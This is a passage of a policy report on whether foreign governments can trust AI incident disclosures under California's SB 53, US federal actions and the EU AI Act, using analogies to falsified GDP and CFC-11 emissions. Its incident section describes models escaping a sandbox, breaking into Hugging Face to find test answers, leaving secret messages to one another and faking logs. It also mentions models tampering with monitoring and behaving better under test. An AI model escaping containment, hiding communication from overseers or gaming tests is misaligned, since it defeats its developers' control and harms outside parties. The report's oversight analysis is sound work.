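*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP with the night-time light that satellites recorded over 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, and uses Freedom House's ratings to measure how autocratic each country was. More economic activity generally produces more light, and governments can't alter the satellite data. Martinez finds that the same increase in light goes with a larger increase in reported GDP in autocracies than in democracies. The difference implies that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 percent, so that true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent.

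Autocracies might really produce more output for each extra unit of light, for instance because they build factories and leave their streets dark. But the gap remains after Martinez adjusts for many differences between countries. It is also wider where governments have more reason to exaggerate or fewer constraints on doing so, which is difficult to explain by street lighting. His method compares autocracies with democracies, however, so it would miss any exaggeration common to both. The 35 percent figure is also an average over very different regimes, so it is a poor estimate for any one of them.

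In the Harris School of Public Policy's interview *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*, Martinez explains that autocracies avoid inflating the parts of their national accounts that outsiders can check, such as foreign trade, which the trading partner also records. They mostly exaggerate public investment and government consumption, which have no independent record.

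Studies disagree about whether China's national figures fit this pattern. A 2017 analysis by the New York Fed used night-time lights to decide how much weight to give bank lending, electricity and rail freight in an alternative estimate of growth. Since 2012, that estimate had never been appreciably lower than the official rate and had often been higher. The analysis found it very unlikely that growth at the end of 2015 was much below 6 percent, although some Wall Street models put it below 3 percent. However, the analysis set its estimate to match the level and trend of official growth before 2012. If the official figures were already too high by then, as Chen and colleagues believe, the estimate would contain part of the same error.

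*Is China Really Growing at 5 Percent?* (Barcelona, Cascaldi-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) finds a different fault, excessive smoothness. By the late 2010s, official Chinese growth was among the steadiest in a sample of 109 economies. The paper's own indicator, based on data including industrial output, retail sales, property and other countries' records of exports to China, fell by 5 percentage points between early 2014 and early 2015 and then recovered, while the official rate hardly moved. The two have stayed close since the start of the pandemic, and the official figures showed the sharp contraction of early 2020. The San Francisco Fed's *How Severe Is China's Slowdown?* (2019) also judged that the official series had been too smooth in the preceding years but was in line with other indicators by mid-2019.

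These studies make it unlikely that China's growth figures are wholly invented. They are weaker evidence against steady exaggeration, because Barcelona and colleagues also take the long-run trend from official GDP. Smoothing is a serious problem for foreign readers because it makes the figures least accurate when the economy turns, which is when readers most need them.

Democracies' figures are not always trustworthy either. CSIS's *Measurement Muddle* notes that economists distrust India's official growth data and have turned to car sales and cargo volumes instead. Greece is a better-documented case. In the spring of 2009, its government expected that year's budget deficit to be 3.7 percent of GDP. After an election that October, the new government raised the figure to 12.5 percent, and the final figure was above 15 percent. The European Commission found that Greek authorities had submitted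 incorrect data and that the statisticians were exposed to political pressure.

Other euro area members were unusually well placed to question Greece's deficit figures, because they had a strong interest in them and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, had already found in 2004 that Greece was understating its deficits. But in 2005 the member states refused to let Eurostat audit national accounts, and they granted it stronger powers only after the crisis. Greek courts did not protect honest reporting either. Andreas Georgiou, who took over the Greek statistical office in 2010, produced deficit figures that Eurostat accepted without reservation, but prosecutors charged him with inflating them. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended sentence for publishing the figures without a vote of his agency's board, and in 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had violated his right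 to a fair trial.

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported weak job growth for July and cut its earlier figures for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Donald Trump dismissed the bureau's head, Erika McEntarfer, the same day, calling the numbers rigged without offering evidence. The bureau routinely revises its figures because some employers answer the survey late, though the revisions are usually smaller.

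Unlike the Greek case, this one involves no known false figure. The bureau continued to publish figures unwelcome to the White House after the dismissal, announcing in September 2025 that employers had added only 22,000 jobs in August and that the economy had lost jobs in June. Replacing one person does not easily change what a statistical agency reports when it has a large career staff and a published method. The dismissal still made the bureau's good news slightly less convincing, because readers now have to allow for the chance that the next head will be influenced by it. An AI regulator that decides case by case whether an incident was "serious" has more discretion than a bureau compiling survey results, so a similar dismissal there could do more damage.

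### When the official figure is close to zero

An overstated growth rate still gives some information about the economy. AI incidents are more like the production of a banned chemical, which countries usually report as zero. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, required countries to stop making CFC-11, a gas used in insulating foam, by 2010. It also requires them to report any production to a UN secretariat. After 2010, countries reported a combined total of less than 500 tonnes a year, compared with about 350,000 tonnes at the peak in the 1980s.

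Measurements from 12 remote stations contradicted these reports, according to NOAA's *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), the American atmospheric agency's summary of a paper by its scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues. The decline of CFC-11 in the air slowed by about half after 2012, when it should have sped up each year if there was no new production. Emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year higher than in the previous decade. Old foam in buildings still leaks the gas, but the leakage rate would have had to double within ten years to account for the rise. Polluted air reaching Hawaii suggested that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia.

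Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used air measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, together with models of the atmosphere, to estimate where the gas was coming from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. They could not identify individual factories, and large parts of the world had no station close enough to detect a regional source. According to ENN's *Two Additional Regions of Asia Were Sources of Banned Ozone-Destroying Chemicals*, later work also found rising emissions from western and tropical Asia.

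Chinese authorities rejected the finding. A centre under the environment ministry said an inspection campaign had shown that significant use of the gas in China was "impossible" (Hou, *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances*, 2019). Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019) gives reasons to doubt the inspections. The ministry had found CFC-11 at only 10 of 1,172 companies, but 18 of the 21 Chinese foam businesses that answered an environmental group's enquiries admitted using it. Staff at one factory in Hebei said they hid their materials after tip-offs that inspectors were coming.

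It is unclear how much the national government knew. Local inspectors had discovered by 2015 that a single company in Shandong had made about 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in under a year, roughly twice the highest annual total being reported for the whole world. In 2017, a provincial official wrote in a trade journal that many firms in Shandong were buying or using the gas illegally. This information did not reach the totals reported under the treaty. The national government may have suppressed it, or nobody may have passed it on, and a foreign government could not have told which from the reported figure.

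Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) puts eastern China's emissions at about 15,000 tonnes a year in 2014 to 2017 and 5,000 in 2019, slightly lower than before the problem began. China stepped up enforcement after the discovery, and China Daily reported that the country planned its own monitoring network. The exposure probably caused much of the fall, but perhaps not all of it. Changes in related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China declined during 2017 and 2018, so the decline may have begun before the first paper appeared in May 2018.

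### What carries over to AI incident reports

An AI incident leaves no trace in the atmosphere for other states to measure. If a model tampers with its own monitoring during an internal test, the only evidence may be logs on the developer's servers and what a few engineers remember. Country C can observe only the incidents that reach its own users, such as a chatbot leaking hospital records. Martinez's finding about trade figures suggests that governments will report such incidents more honestly than internal ones. C should therefore be wary of assuming that reports of internal incidents are as accurate as the reports it can check.

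The size of the distortion in growth figures does not carry over to incident reports. A reader who believed that an autocracy inflated its growth by 35 percent could divide the reported figure by 1.35 to get a usable estimate. A report of no incidents cannot be corrected this way, because it looks the same whether the reporting rate is high or low. Even if C knew that B published half of its incidents, C would not know which developers had the unpublished ones.

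These studies aren't a representative sample of official reporting either. Researchers look for distortion where they already suspect it, so the published record looks worse than official reporting does on average. But they can find distortion only where some outside measure exists, so they miss cases where officials expect nobody to check and have more freedom to mislead. For AI incidents, the lack of outside checks probably matters more than how researchers choose their cases.

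The evidence on extraction is also much stronger than the evidence on release. The results from Gujarat's auditors and China's air monitors give C good reason to think an inspector will find more if the developer neither chooses nor pays that inspector. The main evidence that a regulator independent of its government will publish more is Martinez's comparison between countries, which concerns growth figures and is not experimental.

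The surprise visits in Gujarat required only a second measurement at the same chimney. Another laboratory can similarly check a developer's model report by repeating a test for dangerous capabilities on the same model. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better during it, as Volkswagen's cars did when their software detected an emissions test. Incidents are harder to recheck because they cannot be repeated, so an inspector depends on whatever records the firm kept.

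Some signs of manipulation are visible without outside measurement. False readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit, and China's reported growth was implausibly steady for some years. C could look for similar patterns in AI reports, such as test scores that repeatedly fall just short of the level at which stricter duties begin, or a run of incidents that each did slightly less harm than the law counts as serious. But with so few large developers, such patterns could easily arise by chance, and a regulator that knows C is looking for them can avoid producing them.

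## The United States: state enforcers, federal agencies and the courts

The United States has no general federal law on AI, so the binding duties to report on a model's safety come from the states. State officials enforce them, and the president can neither appoint nor dismiss those officials. The federal government learns about new models mainly through a testing framework that it calls voluntary. A foreign government reading American disclosures therefore relies on several enforcers, some much more independent than others.

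### What California's law makes public

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties, including some disclosure requirements, fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

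| Disclosure | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public | Review every year; publish changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on a new model, with summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments | The public | By the day of release |
| Summary of risk assessments for models used inside the company | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |
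| Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery |

Country C can read the frameworks and the model reports, except for redactions, which the developer must justify. It cannot read the incident reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law. The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not list foreign governments. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed that anonymises and combines the details.

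In the earlier arithmetic, release is close to zero for any incident at a named firm, however independent the enforcer is. C can still learn something from a combined count. Suppose there are five developers, each with a 20 percent chance of an incident and a reporting rate of 0.8. If the yearly report shows no incidents, C can lower its estimate for each developer to 4.8 percent, as it would after five clean public reports. If the report shows one incident, C does not know whose it was, so its estimate rises from 20 to about 24 percent for every developer, including the four that reported nothing.

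SB 53 also covers some statements that developers make voluntarily. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. C could use this rule by asking a developer to answer a question publicly.

### What the state can punish, and whom it protects

The state Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to report an incident, leaves out a required document, makes a false statement the law forbids or breaks its own safety framework. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of that revenue. If the Attorney General caught one hidden incident in four, a developer that cared only about the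 fine would hide any incident that would cost it more than $250,000 to disclose. Bad publicity and lawsuits under other laws are probably stronger deterrents.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so an injured user cannot enforce SB 53 if the Attorney General does nothing. The Office of Emergency Services must review the incident reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to enter a developer's offices or read the developer's logs. The Attorney General can at least demand documents. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, describe the Attorney General's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which suggests that the office had few such specialists when it became responsible for enforcement.

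Employees who know what happened could make up for some of this. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and update the employee monthly.

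California's new whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this narrow scope to late amendments. An engineer in another department has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The new protection also does not cover employees who go to a newspaper or to country C's embassy, so it helps California's officials much more than it helps C.

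### Independent of Washington, but not of Sacramento

Federal officials cannot order California's Attorney General to drop a case. The governor cannot either, because voters elect the Attorney General separately. The Office of Emergency Services is less independent because it is part of the governor's administration.

State politics shaped the law that these officials enforce. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that eight of California's members of Congress had written to him beforehand, calling the bill's concerns "hypothetical". SB 53 was the compromise, and legislators narrowed it further before it passed. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they limited most reportable incidents to those that caused actual harm, cut the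 maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Both bills came from State Senator Scott Wiener, whose 2026 campaign for Congress received hundreds of thousands of dollars in support from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. The money does not seem to have made him more lenient, since in September he joined other lawmakers in calling for leading companies to slow down. People also move between employers in this small field. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list 18 people who wrote or advised on their guide to carrying out SB 53. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Such moves bring in expertise that the state badly needs, but Gilardi and Maggetti also use them as one sign of whether a regulator is independent of its industry.

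California Governor Gavin Newsom became much more willing to regulate after a series of incidents in 2026. In September he signed a law under which the state will certify independent organisations to check AI models for safety risks, and another that sets standards for AI auditors. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), dated September 18, he gave a state agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the certification criteria. He also told the agency to study four possible changes to the law: placing the certified organisations inside developers' laboratories, having them verify safety frameworks and reports, requiring a working "kill switch", and counting more losses of control as reportable incidents.

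The agency's proposals came out on November 18. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a plan under which the state would set minimum safety standards, require independent testing both during training and before release, and widen incident reporting. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to design its successors. These are recommendations, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the Legislature and the next governor will decide whether to act on them. Much will depend on who chooses and pays the testers, as with Gujarat's auditors.

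New York and Illinois have followed California in passing laws. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and argues that this is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

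Having several enforcers does more to get incidents published than to get developers to disclose them. If three states each had an even chance of publishing an incident and decided separately, the chance that at least one would publish it would be 87.5 percent. But all three learn of the incident from the same company, and a developer that hides it from one state will presumably hide it from the others.

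### Can Washington displace the state laws?

In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Its measures included a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court. California Governor Gavin Newsom's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) said the order threatened to pre-empt laws that protect the public. Federal law pre-empts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it, but an executive order normally cannot do so without authority from Congress, which had passed no general AI law by the autumn of 2026. California's SB 53 was still in force when Newsom proposed to strengthen it that November.

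SB 53's own terms defer to the federal government in several ways. The law excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The Office of Emergency Services may also decide that a federal incident-reporting rule is at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer could then comply by following the federal rule, even if that rule did not require it to tell California anything. If the state used this option, the reports might go only to officials whom the president can dismiss.

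### What the president can do to a federal regulator

Congress used to protect regulators from the president by putting a commission in charge, giving its members fixed terms and allowing the president to dismiss them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair competition and deceptive business practices. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, without accusing her of misconduct. On June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners at will, despite the limits Congress wrote into the statute.

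The Federal Reserve, the central bank, is an exception. The Court had already set it apart in a May 2025 order as an unusual, partly private institution with its own historical tradition. A federal AI regulator would resemble the FTC much more, because it would investigate and punish companies. Congress might try to give the regulator the Federal Reserve's structure, but it would still lack that historical tradition.

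Supporters of at-will removal argue that officials who enforce federal law use the president's power, so voters should be able to hold the president responsible for what those officials do. This is a serious argument for American voters, but Country C has no vote. It mainly wants to know whether an official could publish a finding that embarrassed the White House and keep the job. After *Slaughter*, C could learn very little about that from a fixed term in a federal AI statute.

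The ruling has less effect on the federal bodies that already deal with AI. The government's centre for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president could always dismiss. The ruling mostly limits the kinds of agency Congress can create later. Congress can still require developers to publish incidents directly, set deadlines for officials and let outsiders sue when officials miss them. C should give these provisions more weight than the regulator's formal independence, because they do not depend on one official's willingness to resist pressure.

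The FTC's investigation of OpenAI and other developers may soon show how much the change matters. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports from the end of September that the FTC was likely to escalate it. If the FTC accuses a developer, a court can test the accusation, but courts will rarely review a decision to drop the matter. The European Union also relies on the FTC to protect Europeans' personal data in the United States, so the ruling has consequences outside AI.

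### The voluntary framework and the June order

An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the federal government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the government now licenses models in practice. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could offer them again from July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI initially limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6.

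These events probably make the framework good at getting information from developers, because a developer that has watched a competitor lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to give federal testers whatever they ask for. But in early November, The Information's article *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration would not disclose how the framework operates. C therefore cannot tell which tests a model passed or what would have counted as a failure.

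On this point the federal government looks rather like country B, with a well-informed authority that publishes little. The resemblance is limited because an American developer can describe the tests in public if it has not agreed to keep them secret, members of Congress can ask questions, and anyone refused a document can sue under the Freedom of Information Act. But that law exempts classified material and trade secrets, which could cover much of what C would like to see.

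A forced withdrawal is also a kind of disclosure, but it is hard to interpret. C might conclude from the June order that officials had found something dangerous in Anthropic's models. It would also have to consider that the order may have stemmed from Anthropic's bitter dispute with the administration at the time. Officials in Beijing might instead conclude that Washington can control its AI companies whenever it wants to. A published finding from a regulator with some independence would have helped C choose between these explanations.

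### Developers against the government in court

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department shows what a court can do for a developer that resists the president. In early 2026, the company refused to let the department use its AI, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary could use for sabotage. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On March 9, Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the department had relied on two statutes.

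Two courts reached different interim decisions, both before a full hearing of the evidence. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered the case, giving more weight to the military's needs than to the company's financial losses.

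Lin's order is good evidence of judicial independence. A private company opposed the president and the military on a question of national security and won a binding order in 17 days. No company in country B could expect that. The appeals court's decision doesn't show that its judges lacked independence, since independent judges may think they should defer to the military. But for C, the effect of that deference could be similar to the effect of a lack of independence. If the government cited national security to stop a developer from publishing an incident, the developer could get a hearing, but C could not count on it winning. A short order like the one in June can also expire before the courts finish reviewing it.

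Independent courts sometimes reduce what companies must disclose. In 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and policed content such as hate speech. The court held that the law probably violated the companies' right to free speech, which includes a right not to speak. An AI developer could bring a similar challenge to SB 53. That challenge might well fail, because judges are more tolerant of laws that require companies to state plain facts about their products. xAI challenged another California law, which requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block it.

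Courts can also bring out facts that a disclosure law keeps confidential. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in August 2026 after its models attacked another company. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records that he served a subpoena at the end of September. Bonta sued in November. The first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. It accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control.

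These are allegations by an elected politician against an unpopular defendant, and C should not yet treat them as findings. But OpenAI has to answer them, and much of the evidence either side files will be public unless a judge seals it. C may learn more about one incident from this case than from many years of SB 53's anonymised reports.

### The incidents that SB 53 did not reach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through a service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved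 through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16, before OpenAI had connected the intrusion to its own test. According to the complaint, OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so poor monitoring can postpone the duty to report indefinitely.

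The deadline did not matter here because the state decided that OpenAI had no duty to report. An Office of Emergency Services official testified at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. One is harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk. Two others, theft of or tampering with a model and loss of control over a model, count only if somebody dies or is injured. Nobody was hurt, so none of these three applied.

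The fourth kind is less clear. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception substantially increases catastrophic risk and does not happen in a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking, which is not obviously the same as deceiving OpenAI. In late August, after the hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the models had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 of the AI agents had found the message board and 700 had joined the attack. A strict enforcer could have argued that this was a reportable deception, but the state would also have had to show that it increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable lawyers could disagree about that. The state should publish its reasons for a decision this close, but SB 53 does not require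 it to.

The METR and Redwood investigation also had limits. OpenAI gave the researchers access to an 18-day period, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. OpenAI had no duty to give them access, and their report contains far more than the state had required, but a developer that can choose which questions investigators ask keeps much of its control over what they find.

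Similar cases followed. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken into outside systems, and Reuters linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May. SB 53 covered none of these incidents. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June. KQED notes that Google DeepMind, xAI and Chinese developers had disclosed no such incidents but may still have had some. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, admitted at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

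According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. These changes would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but they would not cover a model that deceived its developer and never left the developer's computers.

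### How Australia found out

Australia was in country C's position in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, its public health insurance system. The government learned of this only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

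SB 53 would not have helped Australia even if the breach had met its threshold. OpenAI would have reported to the Office of Emergency Services, which could have passed the report to Washington but had no duty to, and Washington could then have chosen whether to tell Australia. The law does not require anyone to warn a foreign government whose systems a model has entered. Adding that requirement to the widened definition California is considering would be a small change, and it would help C more than a tougher penalty would.

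The law did not require anyone to report either of these incidents, so an independent enforcer had no mandated report to release. There is no sign that a president, governor or minister suppressed them. The independent parts of the American system become useful mainly after an incident is known, when the Attorney General can demand documents, a judge can rule on the dispute and the developer can publicly contradict the government.

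How much this helps C depends on the type of incident. If a model attacks a private company, the victim can reveal it, as Hugging Face did. If a model misbehaves only inside the developer's network, C has to rely on voluntary disclosure or an employee willing to speak out. C has the least protection when the model is doing secret work for the Defense Department. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity and gives way to conflicting federal contracts, the president can dismiss the officials in charge, and judges defer most to the government in such cases. A clean American record is therefore weakest as evidence about military AI, which is the use a rival government would most want reassurance about.

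## The European Union: the AI Office and the Court of Justice

The European Union regulates AI models through one law, the AI Act of 2024. The act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the act. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to demand information, test models and fine developers. It has far stronger powers than California's officials, but it keeps most of what it learns confidential.

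### What developers report, and to whom

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service (Marcelin, 2026), gives GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it is capable enough to cause harm across society. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can designate other models.

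| Disclosure | Recipient | What country C can normally read |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, including training methods and test results | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Nothing |
| Information for companies that build products on the model | Those companies | Only what they pass on |
| Summary of the training data | The public | All of it |
| Safety framework and model reports (systemic risk only) | AI Office | Summaries, if the developer publishes them |
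| Serious incident report (systemic risk only) | AI Office and sometimes national authorities | Nothing |

The training data summary, the one document that every developer must publish, contains little about safety. According to IDPC's *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, it lists the main data collections and is meant to help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described leading commercial developers as slow to publish adequate summaries in January 2026, when the Commission could not yet fine them.

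The frameworks and model reports come from a voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. Signatories promise to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, which leaves them a lot of discretion. California requires publication of both documents, so C may learn more about the same American model from California, even though it is the weaker enforcer.

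Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines these as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, so its threshold is much lower than California's. The Code adds deadlines, such as two days for disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which gives developers slightly less reason to avoid reporting.

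C does not see these reports because Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule, obliges the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, investigations and national security when they handle information from developers. The rule does not prevent a developer from disclosing its own incident, and it lets the Commission share confidential information with a foreign regulator under an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy.

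C should ask for such an agreement. Suppose the AI Office learns of 80 percent of serious incidents and passes half of them on, which makes r 0.4. If p is 20 percent, a year without bad news would then lower C's estimate to 13 percent. Without the agreement, hearing nothing from the AI Office would leave the estimate at 20 percent.

### The powers in force since August 2026

On its website for companies, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and expects them to intensify now that it has stronger powers in reserve. These talks are private, so C may see a developer improve its safeguards without knowing what was wrong with the old ones.

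Article 91 lets the Commission formally request documents or information, stating its purpose and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it, and demand access to the model, including its source code. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel, a group of experts the Commission selects.

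Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to meet its legal duties or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also order measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Developers have a right to be heard first except in an emergency, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to breaches of the Act, refusing access to a model and misleading answers. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. If the Commission caught one hidden incident in four and always imposed the maximum, the expected fine would be €150 million, compared with $250,000 in California on the same assumptions. Actual fines would probably be well below the maximum, but even a tenth of it could change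 a company's decision about whether to hide an incident.

The AI Office may have more trouble catching violators. Articles 91 to 93 do not let officials enter a developer's premises, although the EU's law on online platforms gives the Commission that power. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models has 36 people, and that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Access may improve now that the Commission can punish a refusal.

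An official told Soares that the whole office had 145 staff, and the Commission has proposed 38 more for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation for at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on the models, so insiders could help make up for the shortage of staff.

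The Act reaches American and Chinese developers because they want European customers, so the EU can demand answers from those developers directly and rely less on foreign regulators. But a developer with no European business has little to lose by refusing, and an order to withdraw a model achieves little once people have downloaded its weights, as they can with many Chinese models. Information requests can also fail against companies that do sell in Europe. Sorainen (2026) reports that, in a case under a different EU law, the Commission took the preliminary view that Temu, an online marketplace with Chinese origins, had failed to answer several requests about its management, IT systems and business records.

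### The first information requests

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 in the last week of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave that timing in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on August 26. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on September 1. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24. His firm represents developers, so he may have seen the letters.

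The Commission sent two sets of questions. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules. According to Virkkunen, these were developers that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal questions. Some developers of the "most advanced" models also received questions about safety. The Commission asked how they stopped people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outsiders' safety recommendations and how they monitored a model after release. Virkkunen said that some developers received no such request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

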